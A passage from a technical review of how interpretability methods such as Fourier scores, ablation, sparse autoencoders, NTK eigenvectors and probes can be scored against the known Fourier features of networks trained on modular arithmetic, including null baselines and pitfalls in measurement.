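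This correction can instead favor low-dimensional irreps too much. Suppose a neuron has 60% of its energy in the six-dimensional irrep and 40% in a four-dimensional one. Dividing each share by the squared dimension gives 0.017 and 0.025, so the four-dimensional irrep ranks first. Recording the raw shares and comparing each with its chance level is safer.

Sivasankar also documents two easy mistakes. The first is to rank the two irreps in a complex-conjugate pair separately, such as the frequencies k and p − k. A real-valued neuron has exactly equal energy in both, so in an earlier version of the code, rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁴ decided which one a neuron counted towards. On one group of 72 elements, a layer whose neurons all shared a frequency scored 0.52 instead of 1. The second mistake is to leave out some irreps. For non-commutative groups, the measure ranks only irreps of dimension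 two or more, but networks trained on the 32 symmetries of a 16-sided polygon had about half of their energy in one-dimensional irreps.

Averaging over inputs with the same product can also miss neurons that affect the output. Suppose a neuron multiplies one entry of ρ(a) by one entry of ρ(b). If the column of the first entry matches the row of the second, the average is proportional to an entry of ρ(ab). Otherwise the average is zero for every product ab, so the measurement misses the neuron. Transforming the input weights as well avoids this.

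### Deleting frequencies

A frequency can have a lot of energy without affecting the answer, so the list needs a causal test. In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure the damage. Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the output scores in turn. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

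That last number is less impressive than it looks because the network was already almost perfect, with a starting loss of 0.00000024. The reverse test is more convincing. Deleting the ten labelled directions from the neuron activations and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

Ablating one frequency at a time can miss features the network uses. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on the same modulo-113 task and found its energy concentrated in six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so a researcher who tested them only singly and looked only at accuracy might conclude that the network used none of them. But when Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% after two, then fell to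 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four, 6.2% after five, and chance (0.885%) after all six.

Any one frequency can pick out the right answer, so removing one of six reduces the margin but is unlikely to change the answer. Loss is sensitive to the margin, which is probably why Nanda and colleagues could detect each frequency separately. A good test measures both loss and accuracy, and removes the frequencies both one at a time and together.

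The effect of a deletion also depends on which matrix it is made in. In Rangamani's network, each pair of important directions in the output matrix belonged to one frequency, so a single frequency could be deleted without affecting the others. In the earlier matrices the directions mixed frequencies, so deleting one frequency also weakened others.

### How closely other architectures match

Several studies from 2026 measured Fourier structure in other networks, each with a different score.

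Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained three networks on addition modulo 97 until they generalised, then computed the share of embedding energy in the five strongest frequencies. An even spread would give about 10%. The share was 98.5% for a transformer, and 74.7% and 75.6% for two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks without attention). These are single runs, and the cut-off at five is arbitrary. Rangamani's recurrent networks used six to eight frequencies, depending on the run, so some of the remaining quarter of the MLPs' energy may belong to other frequencies they use. The transformer's five include frequency 0, the trivial irrep, which can't help distinguish one input from another. Each network had a different list of frequencies.

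Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) took the ten directions along which a transformer's final activations vary most in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They correlated the activations along each direction with the cosine and sine of a + b at every frequency, kept the best match for each direction, and averaged the ten results. The score was 0.115 at the start of training and about 0.62 when the network generalised. The starting score is about what the best of 96 chance correlations over 512 examples would give.

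Truong and colleagues also trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, and its best correlation never exceeded 0.052. The network memorised the training examples, and its accuracy on other pairs stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, so the low correlation isn't evidence that a network can learn the task without Fourier features. Truong and colleagues suggest that attention favours Fourier features in a way that MLPs don't. Manir and Rupa's results count against this, because their MLPs generalised and had strongly periodic embeddings. With too little weight decay, the same MLPs memorised and never generalised, so the training settings more likely explain the failure.

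A low score can also come from a network that has learned the task perfectly well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, define the Fourier fraction as the share of a hidden layer's energy that lies in functions of a + b, leaving out the constant. In 20 ReLU networks that added modulo 31 with more than 90% accuracy on held-out pairs, the fraction was only about 0.12. They point out that it is just 2/5 even in the network with the largest possible margin, whose neurons each have a single frequency and square the sum of two waves of equal size. Leaving out the phases,

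(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½cos 2wa + ½cos 2wb + cos w(a+b) + cos w(a−b).

A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the four waves have energies in the ratio ¼ : ¼ : 1 : 1. The wave in a + b therefore has 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the total energy. The other three waves are by-products of squaring that cancel when the output layer sums many neurons, so 0.4 is a perfect result here.

None of these measurements comes from a network that learned modular addition without Fourier structure. The score a perfect network would get varies a great deal between them, so a researcher has to work out that score before using any of them.

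### A score that ignores what the theorems leave open

The theorems determine the irreps but leave some details free, such as the phase in the case of addition, and a fair score must not depend on them. The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w in each neuron, but the first two phases can be anything. A neuron with weights cos(wa + 90°) matches the prediction perfectly, yet its correlation with cos(wa) is zero.

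Truong and colleagues' score has a milder form of this problem because it compares each direction with the cosine and the sine separately. A perfect wave with a phase halfway between the two has a correlation of only 0.71 with either, and the best match averages 0.90 over all phases. Phase may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.62 and 1.

For a non-commutative group, the choice of coordinates for the matrices is also arbitrary. A four-dimensional irrep ρ of S5 assigns a 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation, so it gives 16 functions on the group, one per matrix entry. Changing coordinates replaces ρ(g) with Qρ(g)Q⁻¹ for some fixed invertible matrix Q. This is the same irrep, but each of the 16 new functions is a linear combination of the old ones, and together they span the same 16-dimensional subspace.

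The natural score therefore compares subspaces. Let u₁, …, uₘ be an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) of the subspace that a method finds, and v₁, …, vₙ an orthonormal basis of the predicted one. The subspace overlap is

overlap = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

For a fixed j, the sum over i is the squared length of the projection of vⱼ onto the method's subspace, so it depends on the subspace and not on the basis used to describe it. If the two subspaces coincide, every projection has length 1 and the overlap equals their common dimension. In the phase example, a method that returns cos(wa + φ) and sin(wa + φ) scores 2cos²φ + 2sin²φ = 2, the maximum for a plane.

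Interpretability methods usually return directions in activation space, whereas the predicted features are functions of the inputs. Because the table of input pairs is finite, the researcher can easily convert a direction into a function by recording the activation along it for every pair.

The table for addition modulo 29 has 29² = 841 pairs. The functions of a + b that average to zero form a 28-dimensional subspace, spanned by a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies. If a method returned a random 56-dimensional subspace, each of the 56 × 28 = 1,568 terms (uᵢ · vⱼ)² in the overlap would average 1/841, so the overlap would average 1,568/841 ≈ 1.86 out of a possible 28. The standard deviation is about 0.06, so an overlap of 2.5 would be far outside what random subspaces produce.

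But real layers aren't random subspaces. A layer that only adds up its input embeddings, before any nonlinearity, can compute only functions of the form f(a) + g(b). Those that average to zero form a 56-dimensional subspace. Its overlap with the functions of a + b is 0, because for each fixed a, the functions of a + b sum to zero over b. So this layer scores below chance even if its embeddings are perfect sines and cosines. The answer key must therefore state which predicted subspace belongs to which layer: waves in a and in b separately for the embedding, and waves in a + b for the output.

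Dividing the overlap by 28 gives the share of the predicted subspace that the method found, and dividing it by 56 gives the share of the method's subspace that was predicted. Both scores are needed, because a method that returned all 841 dimensions would score 1 on the first.

The sum of the phases and the rank of a block, which He and colleagues predict to be one, also don't depend on the choice of basis, so a stricter test could include these finer predictions.

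### Baselines where there is nothing to find

Random vectors are the weakest null baseline, because untrained networks already have some structure. Sivasankar measured how far the neurons in a layer agree on one irrep, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). For S5, 95% of noise samples scored below 0.08, while 95% of 200 untrained networks scored below 0.40. Untrained networks may score higher because averaging over inputs with the same product resembles an operation that the group Fourier transform simplifies, though Sivasankar didn't test this. A trained S5 network that scored 0.3 would exceed the threshold for noise but not the one for untrained networks.

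A third baseline is the Fourier basis of the wrong group. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and in this order multiplication becomes addition of positions modulo 6. A Fourier transform over the natural order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 uses the wrong group structure. Sivasankar applied both orders, and random ones, to the same activations of 60 networks trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. In 59 of the 60 networks, agreement reached a threshold of 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps earlier with the correct order than with the natural order or random ones.

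Sivasankar found and corrected a flaw in the comparison. Untrained networks scored higher in the correct order than in the natural one (0.24 against 0.05 at the 95% level, modulo 97), so the same threshold was easier to reach in the correct order. When the score in each order had to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level, the score in the correct order still reached its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus.

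Wrong bases can also score well above zero. In an artificial layer whose neurons all had one frequency, the correct order scored 1.00, the natural order typically 0.35 and random orders 0.40. Sometimes a basis meant as a wrong control is close to the right one. For pairs of numbers that each add modulo 5, listing the elements in dataset order gave artificial layers a perfect score, because the irreps that depend only on the second number are exact Fourier waves of that list. It therefore helps to try any such control on an artificial layer first.

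In networks with key frequencies, the unused frequencies provide another baseline, probably the most demanding one. The modulo-113 transformer uses five frequencies and leaves 51 unused. All 56 are equally good candidates in theory, so a method that works on this network should find the five it uses and not the others.

### Interpretability of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing many locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem. It collects reports that probes, SAEs and causal analysis methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

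Its own experiments used probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes trained to predict whether film reviews were positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies significantly. Much of the information was already present in the input words, and passing it through random layers didn't destroy it.

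The remedy it proposes is a simple test. Run the method on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100. Running the test takes little compute for large models and almost none for group networks. *Dead Salmons* calls the test a low bar, since it shows only that training made a difference. Partly trained networks are a harder comparison, and grokking provides a particularly good one. At epoch 1,400, the modulo-113 transformer had the same architecture and training data as the final network and had fitted its training examples, but it wasn't yet using the key frequencies. A method that reported the same features at epoch 1,400 as at the end of training would be describing something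 other than the learned algorithm.

A deeper problem, according to *Dead Salmons*, is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. Its example is a system that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Deleting either node alone leaves the output intact, so "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" both pass the usual test. Only setting one node to a new value while leaving the other alone reveals that both matter. Rangamani's recurrent network behaves similarly, since removing any one frequency barely affects it. Known ground truth lets a researcher see when a method has reported one sufficient subset as the whole mechanism, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity from the method's output.

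### Are the labels circular?

The Fourier transform is a way of interpreting a network. If a researcher uses it to find the key frequencies and then grades another method by whether it finds the same ones, the test partly measures agreement between two methods. They could agree because of a shared bias, such as favouring the parts of the activations with the most variance.

The circularity is only partial, because group theory fixes the 56 candidate planes before training. The theorems also predict, for the networks they cover, that each neuron has one frequency and that its two input phases sum to its output phase. The choice of five planes out of the 56, one of about 3.8 million possibilities, comes from the trained weights. Ablation supports that choice with a different kind of evidence, because it measures the network's answers rather than its energy. But Nanda and colleagues looked at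 the weights before choosing which directions to delete, and they described the periodic structure as surprising. Their labels are therefore good evidence about that network, but weaker evidence than a list written down before training would have been.

Researchers can at least fix everything else in advance. Sivasankar set the thresholds, random seeds and training lengths before the main runs, after withdrawing claims from an earlier version of the paper whose significance test turned out to be meaningless. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose which stretch of training to measure before drawing the 20 runs they report. Researchers building an answer key could likewise set the energy cut-off on one group of networks and apply it unchanged to others.

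Some networks can also be labeled without using their trained weights. A wide network under Morwani and colleagues' conditions should contain every frequency, so there are no false candidates to test whether a method reports frequencies that the network doesn't use. With Kunin and colleagues' encoding vectors, a researcher can leave chosen frequencies out of the input. This creates false candidates, but they are easy to reject.

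The most promising option may be a result from He and colleagues that predicts each neuron's final frequency from its starting weights. It would give every neuron a label before training, and a method could get any of these labels wrong. But the result covers only commutative groups, quadratic neurons and training on the whole table, so it gives no advance labels for the modulo-113 transformer or for networks trained on S5.

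## Testing sparse autoencoders and other feature-finding methods

The predicted features for the modulo-113 transformer are five planes, one for each key frequency. An SAE returns single directions, and its training keeps the penalty on their coefficients low. Before running an SAE, a researcher can therefore calculate which dictionary would have the lowest penalty if the network's features were exactly the predicted ones. That dictionary does not consist of sines and cosines.

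### The cheapest dictionary for one circle

Suppose an embedding uses only frequency k. It places each residue a from 0 to p − 1 at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, so the p residues are evenly spaced on the unit circle. The dictionary columns have length 1, and the L1 penalty for a point is the sum of the coefficients that reconstruct it.

A dictionary of derived features needs four columns (+cos, −cos, +sin and −sin) because the coefficients can't be negative. The coefficients for a point at angle θ then sum to |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This sum is 1 for points on an axis and 1.41 for points halfway between two axes, and it averages 4/π ≈ 1.27.

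The dictionary could instead have one column for each residue, pointing at that residue's point. Each point then needs only one column with coefficient 1, so its coefficients sum to 1. No dictionary can achieve a smaller sum, because columns of length 1 whose coefficients sum to less than 1 can't reach a point at distance 1 from the origin.

Between these extremes, n evenly spaced columns have an average L1 penalty of tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.27 for four columns, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. Training therefore pushes an SAE with spare columns to divide the circle into ever shorter arcs.

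### Several frequencies

A network with m key frequencies of equal size places each residue on m unit circles in separate planes, at distance √m from the origin. Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies, which would give a distance of √5 if the frequencies were equal in size.

| Dictionary | Columns (p = 113, m = 5) | Active columns per residue | L1 cost | Cost for m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
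| One column per residue | 113 | 1 | √m | 2.24 |
| One column per residue on each circle | 565 | 5 | m | 5 |
| ±cos and ±sin for each frequency | 20 | 10 | 1.27m on average | 6.37 |

The first dictionary is a lookup table of residues, and it again has the lowest possible sparsity penalty. Its advantage over the derived features grows with the number of frequencies. Some SAEs limit the number of active columns instead of penalising the sum of the coefficients, but the lookup table also has the fewest active columns.

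An SAE computes its coefficients with one linear map and a ReLU, which could stop it from picking out single residues. For a single frequency modulo 113, this is a real obstacle because neighbouring points on the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the encoder would have to magnify the difference between them about 650 times. But with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), taken at equal size, the most similar residues are 16 apart and have a similarity of only 0.52, so the encoder needs to magnify their difference only about twofold. Using several frequencies widens the network's margin between right and wrong answers, and for the same reason it makes the residues easy for an SAE to separate.

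An SAE with fewer than 113 columns can't have one for every residue, but a shortage of columns doesn't lead it to the derived features either, because the L1 penalty favors mixing frequencies. For two frequencies, replacing the directions cos₁ and cos₂ with (cos₁ + cos₂)/√2 and (cos₁ − cos₂)/√2 rebuilds the activations just as well and lowers the average L1 penalty per direction from 0.637 to about 0.573. For a fixed variance, the penalty is lower when most values are small, and a sum of two cosines is close to zero more often than a pure cosine, which is often near its extremes.

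Something similar holds for non-commutative groups. If an embedding stores all 16 entries of a four-dimensional irrep of S5, each permutation becomes an orthogonal 4 × 4 matrix, a point at distance 2 from the origin. With one dictionary column per permutation, the activations for each point sum to 2. With one column for each signed matrix entry, they sum to at least 4 in any choice of coordinates, because each of the four rows has length 1, so its absolute values add up to at least 1.

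### Is the lookup table a wrong answer?

The column for 17 is active exactly when the input is 17, and deleting it damages exactly the sums that involve 17. It therefore meets both of Barez and colleagues' conditions for a feature, since it predicts a concept and affects how the network handles that concept. It would also be easy to label.

But the lookup table is not evidence of what the network learned. Such a table exists for any 113 distinct points with similar lengths and enough separation, including those in the network's random embedding before training. An SAE could therefore return equally clean columns at the first epoch, after memorisation and after grokking.

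It also doesn't explain the computation. The LessWrong post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as an angle and computes "3 hours later" by rotating the angle by 45°. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, would tend to learn a feature for each time of day and map each one to its counterpart three hours later, whereas a single rotation matrix handles every time. Describing modular addition through residues has the same problem on a larger scale, since it amounts to listing all 12,769 entries of the addition table. Describing it through waves takes two trigonometric identities and a list of five frequencies.

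So the lookup table accurately describes what the embedding stores, but it poorly describes what the later layers do with it. The SAE still retains the derived features, since its 113 columns lie on the five circles and a Fourier transform across the columns recovers the frequencies. But a researcher who reads the columns one at a time, as people usually do with SAEs, would not notice the circles.

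This makes an SAE hard to score fairly. If the score is the subspace overlap between the dictionary columns and the predicted directions, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well will pass, because its columns must span the space that the activations occupy. If the score instead compares the coefficients, as functions of the input, with the predicted waves, the lookup table covers all ten predicted dimensions but also 102 others. In a network that uses every frequency, there are no extra dimensions, and subspace overlap can't distinguish the lookup table from the waves. This is because, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note, waves and indicators of the individual sums, such as "a + b = 17", span the functions of a + b with average zero equally well.

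A score for single columns does separate lookup columns from correct cosine columns. The coefficient of a lookup column is 1 for one residue and 0 for the rest, so its variance is spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, 1.8% in each. The coefficient of a perfect +cos column is a cosine with its negative half cut off, and 84% of its variance is at the right frequency. A 90% cut-off would therefore reject a perfect +cos column unless the researcher first merged it with its −cos partner. The +cos and −cos columns are each active for about half of all residues, which would make them look suspicious in a language model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the frequently active columns of language-model SAEs tend to come in opposite pairs, and argue that they are real features.

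One could also use a group SAE, which penalises the joint size of a set of coefficients, so the penalty for a cosine and a sine in one group is 1 per frequency instead of 1.27. For one frequency, the derived features then have the same penalty as the lookup table. For five, their penalty falls from 6.37 to 5, still well above the lookup table's 2.24. The LessWrong post *Negative Results on Group SAEs* says that one obstacle is the lack of a clear way to measure success, since researchers know of only a few circular features in language models. Modular networks could supply any number of known circular features.

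### Activations over pairs of inputs

The embedding of the modulo-113 network has only 113 different activations. Later layers depend on both inputs, and the lookup table changes with them.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a study of one transformer in detail and 150 others as a check, describes the first step. Attention averages the representations of the two numbers before the neurons act on them, and the neurons then double the frequency. The reason for the doubling is visible in the identity

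½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2),

and in the matching one for sines. The averaged point has the angle w(a+b)/2, half of what the answer requires, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. Pairs of inputs therefore fill a disc instead of lying on a circle.

There are 6,441 distinct averages, one for each unordered pair. A dictionary with one column per residue uses two columns for each pair, with a sparsity penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. With one column per pair, the penalty is about 1.56. In an SAE wide enough to hold 6,441 columns, the penalty would therefore favor learning combinations such as "17 and 52" instead of their parts. The LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* discusses the same tendency in toy models with planted features. A reader's comment on the post adds that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and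 that the SAE's training data don't show which pair the designers started from.

After the nonlinearity of a quadratic network, waves of a + b and of a − b each have 40% of the energy, and each input's own waves have 10%. Suppose a dictionary has one column for each value of a, b, a + b and a − b modulo 113, or 452 columns in total. Each input pair then activates four columns, and the L1 sparsity penalty for an activation vector of length 1 is 2√0.4 + 2√0.1 ≈ 1.90. A dictionary with one column for each of the 12,769 input pairs has a penalty of 1 but needs 28 times as many columns, so the first dictionary is more likely at ordinary sizes. A researcher would then find a column that is active whenever the answer is 17 and might wrongly conclude that the network computes each answer separately.

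The neurons can provide a baseline. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a two-layer network with 512 neurons in which each neuron has a single frequency and together they cover all 11 available frequencies. An SAE trained on these neurons starts from activations already sorted by frequency. If its columns were less pure in frequency than the neurons, the SAE would have made the network harder to interpret.

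### Eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

The most direct test of a feature-finding method against Fourier features used neither an SAE nor any other trained dictionary. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined the empirical neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂W)(∂f(x′)/∂W), summing over all the weights W,

where f is the score of one answer. The kernel is large when a small change to the weights that raises the score for x also raises it for x′. For addition modulo 29 it is an 841 × 841 matrix, and each of its eigenvectors contains one number per input pair. An eigenvector is therefore a function of the inputs, and Lin could compare it directly with the predicted waves. The kernel has a firm theoretical role only in networks whose weights hardly move during training. Networks that grok are not of this kind, and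 Lin presents the use of the kernel on them as a conjecture to test.

The first test network had 512 quadratic neurons and trained on 70% of the table. Its eigenvalues fell sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. Each family of waves has 28 members, so each block of 56 eigenvalues is the right size for two families. Lin then computed the subspace overlaps, where 28 means complete overlap.

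| Eigenvectors | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Next 56 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first block spans the waves in a and in b, and the second spans the waves in a + b and a − b. The random vectors score almost exactly at chance level.

The score of 27.54 doesn't show that the method can detect what the network learned, because the first block was already aligned with the waves before training. Lin traces this early alignment to the form of the kernel. The kernel's first-layer part contains a factor that is zero unless the two input pairs share a number in the same position, and in a random network the remaining entries are roughly equal. Shifting all values of a by the same amount therefore leaves this part of the kernel nearly unchanged, and waves are the eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry. Lin reads this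 as a sign that the network's use of Fourier features might have been predictable before training.

The second block does change with training. Its overlap with the waves in a + b started small and rose smoothly through grokking, from about epoch 75 to epoch 100, with the fastest rise near the start. But the 28 waves span every function of a + b with average zero, so even here the overlap shows only that the eigenvectors depend on the sum or the difference of the inputs, not that they are waves.

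Lin's second network, a one-layer transformer trained on half of the modulo-29 table, avoids this weakness. It used only two of the 14 frequencies, 1 and 12, so the predicted subspace has four dimensions and a method can pick the wrong frequencies. In the attention layer and the MLP's two weight matrices, the top five eigenvectors had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4 with the waves in the two inputs at frequencies 1 and 12. At the output layer, the top five had an overlap of 3.97 with the waves in a + b. Random vectors had overlaps of 0.10 to 0.16. The fifth eigenvector in each set is probably a constant.

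Lin repeated the experiment with four other seeds, for 4,000 epochs each. The overlaps at the output layer are listed below, sorted by how well the network had generalised.

| Test accuracy | Key frequencies | Overlap with waves in a + b | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 of 4 | 98.5% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 of 8 | 55% |

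Four runs are too few to establish a trend, but the ordering makes sense. A network with 67% accuracy has not finished learning the algorithm, so the key frequencies only partly describe what it computes. Its low score may come from the network, the method or both. Lin also took more eigenvectors for networks with more key frequencies, which gave the method some information about how many features to find.

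Lin's formulas give a simple explanation for the best scores. For the output layer, the kernel is the table of inner products between the network's final activations for every pair of inputs. For the MLP's output matrix, it is the same table for the hidden activations, up to a scale factor. The top eigenvectors of such a table are the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, except that the mean has not been subtracted, which would account for the constant eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method far older than neural-network interpretability, would therefore also achieve the 3.97.

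That is plausible, because ten directions account for almost all of the output matrix in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. In recurrent networks, Rangamani found that the output matrix's rank was exactly twice the number of significant frequencies in every run. When a network uses only ten directions, simple linear algebra can find the space they span, so a test of a new method needs to check whether it can also split this space into the right pieces.

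The kernel isn't necessarily equivalent to PCA in the earlier layers, where it also depends on what the later layers do with the activations. Lin notes that all the results are correlational, since no experiment changed the network along an eigenvector to see whether its answers changed.

Fourier waves can also appear without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained kernel machines, which have no internal layers, on arithmetic modulo 61. After each fit, they computed which input directions most affected the predictions, rescaled the inputs to match and fitted again. Training accuracy was 100% in every round, while test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. By then the matrix of influential directions consisted of circulant blocks, in which each row repeats the row above it, shifted by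 one place. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared only after they reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are Fourier waves, whatever its entries. Mallinar and colleagues found that kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily even with random circulant features. A method that returns waves on a modular task may therefore have detected only the task's shift symmetry. Its ranking of the frequencies is better evidence that it has found something specific to the network, and Lin's transformer experiment is the only one of these that tests the ranking.

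### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), from Apollo Research and elsewhere, designed a method to find directions that matter for the rest of the computation. They tested it on networks with key frequencies and compared it with PCA. The method starts with PCA in each layer, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance. Then, working backwards from the output, it computes how each direction in a layer affects each direction in the next for every input. It rotates the layer to line up with the strongest effects and drops directions that have no effect.

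Five transformers were trained on addition modulo 113 with different seeds. The known algorithm gave three predictions to check: the method should discard directions that the network doesn't use, each remaining direction should mostly have one frequency, and directions with different frequencies should interact little.

The Local Interaction Basis did best at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, PCA returned about 14 of them across the five networks, and the Local Interaction Basis returned 3. In the final layer, PCA returned many and the Local Interaction Basis none. PCA includes any direction along which the activations vary a lot, even if no later layer uses it.

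On the second, it did no better than PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten directions in each of three layers and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in a single Fourier term.

| Seed | Local Interaction Basis | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

The new method's lead comes from one seed, and without that seed PCA is slightly ahead, 63 to 61. About half of the top directions mix frequencies under either method. Some of this mixing may be legitimate. Bushnaq and colleagues expected mostly pure directions before the attention layer, where a product of two frequencies would create useless terms, but not necessarily in the later layers. PCA also cannot separate frequencies of equal strength, because any axes fit equally well in a space where the variance is the same in all directions.

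To measure interactions, they deleted as many connections between directions as they could while keeping accuracy above 99.9%. Across the attention layer, the Local Interaction Basis always needed fewer connections than PCA. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two. They then ran a clustering algorithm on the connections, hoping to get one cluster per frequency. The clusters mostly matched the frequencies 49, 38 and 36 in the network they chose to display, with a tuned setting of the algorithm. The match was less clear in the other networks, and they concluded that the clustering was unreliable.

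The Local Interaction Basis would have looked like a modest success if judged only by accuracy after deletion, but comparison with the known Fourier features showed that its directions were no purer than those of PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't run an SAE on these networks, although they said that SAEs gave the most interpretable results of any method at the time.

### Crosscoders with an interaction penalty

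The test closest to an SAE experiment uses crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct the activations of several layers from one set of coefficients. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) adds a penalty to crosscoder training. For every neuron and every model input, the penalty applies to the contributions of all dictionary features except the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. If one feature accounts for nearly all of a neuron's input, researchers can work out the neuron's behaviour without considering how features combine.

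In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, the penalty raised the dominant feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92% with 25% more reconstruction error. In a modular-addition transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, the share could also reach 60%, but beyond that the reconstruction error rose sharply.

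The paper argues that no single feature can dominate because each neuron receives at least a sine and a cosine, which carry independent information. This is probably right in outline, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 60%. If a neuron received exactly one sine and one cosine, each as its own dictionary feature, with weights set by a random phase, the larger contribution would average ½ + 4 ln 2/π² ≈ 78% of the total. A limit of 60% suggests either that neurons receive more than these two features or that the crosscoder's features aren't sines and cosines.

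The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it measured only how well the crosscoder rebuilt the activations, not whether any feature matched a Fourier wave. The result is still a useful warning, since the penalty relies on the assumption that one feature at a time drives each neuron, which fails in a network with a known algorithm.

### SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition

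A short literature search found no study that scores an SAE or a transcoder against derived irreps, for modular addition or for a non-commutative group such as S5. It also found none for parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods that break down a network's weights instead of its activations. The SAE calculations above are therefore predictions. They are easy to test because the networks are tiny and every possible input is available. An experiment would need to vary the number of columns, include SAEs trained on the untrained network, and report the frequencies of single columns as well as the subspace overlap.

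Parameter decomposition seems at first to suit these networks better. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that each read one direction and write another. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible mattering for any one input. Pieces that are always active on the same inputs can then be combined into one component, so the method can represent a rotation as a single component with two pieces instead of the lookup table a transcoder would produce. The paper tests the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, but not on group networks. *interpreting lm parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a successor of the method to full language models. It mentions an earlier test in which the approach found induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in a small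 transformer.

The same requirement that few pieces be active may cause trouble for modular addition. One of the toy networks maps five inputs into two dimensions. The LessWrong post on parameter decomposition explains that two pieces would be enough to build the matrix, but both would be active on most inputs, so the method uses five pieces, one per input. The embedding matrix of the modulo-113 transformer has the same form, with 113 inputs and about ten important dimensions. The method would probably split it into 113 pieces, one per residue, which is the lookup table again.

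The later layers are difficult because the network uses all of its key frequencies for almost every input. If pieces with different frequencies are always active together, the method has no basis for separating them and would combine the five frequencies into one component of rank ten. But where attention averages the two embeddings, the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) makes each frequency nearly vanish for some values of a − b, and these values differ between frequencies. On those inputs the method could switch off one frequency and keep the others, which might be enough to separate them.

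## Testing probes: features that can be read out and features that are used

A researcher chooses which property a probe looks for before training it, so the probe can't return a lookup table instead of the expected waves. The usual error is a false positive, where the probe finds a property that the network represents but doesn't use. This error is hard to catch in a language model because nobody has a list of the properties the model ignores. Such a list exists for group networks. The modulo-113 transformer uses five frequencies, so the other 51 are known negatives. A researcher can run the same probe on all 56 and count how many of the 51 it finds.

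### Why a probe can read every frequency

The embedding has 113 rows, one per residue, and 128 columns. A linear probe for frequency k needs one weight per column, such that the weighted sum of each row a equals cos(2πka/113). This gives 113 equations in 128 unknowns, which have a solution for any target values, including random ones, if the rows are linearly independent. The rows of a random matrix of this size are linearly independent with probability 1. Linear probes can therefore read out the cosine and sine of all 56 frequencies exactly, even before the model is trained.

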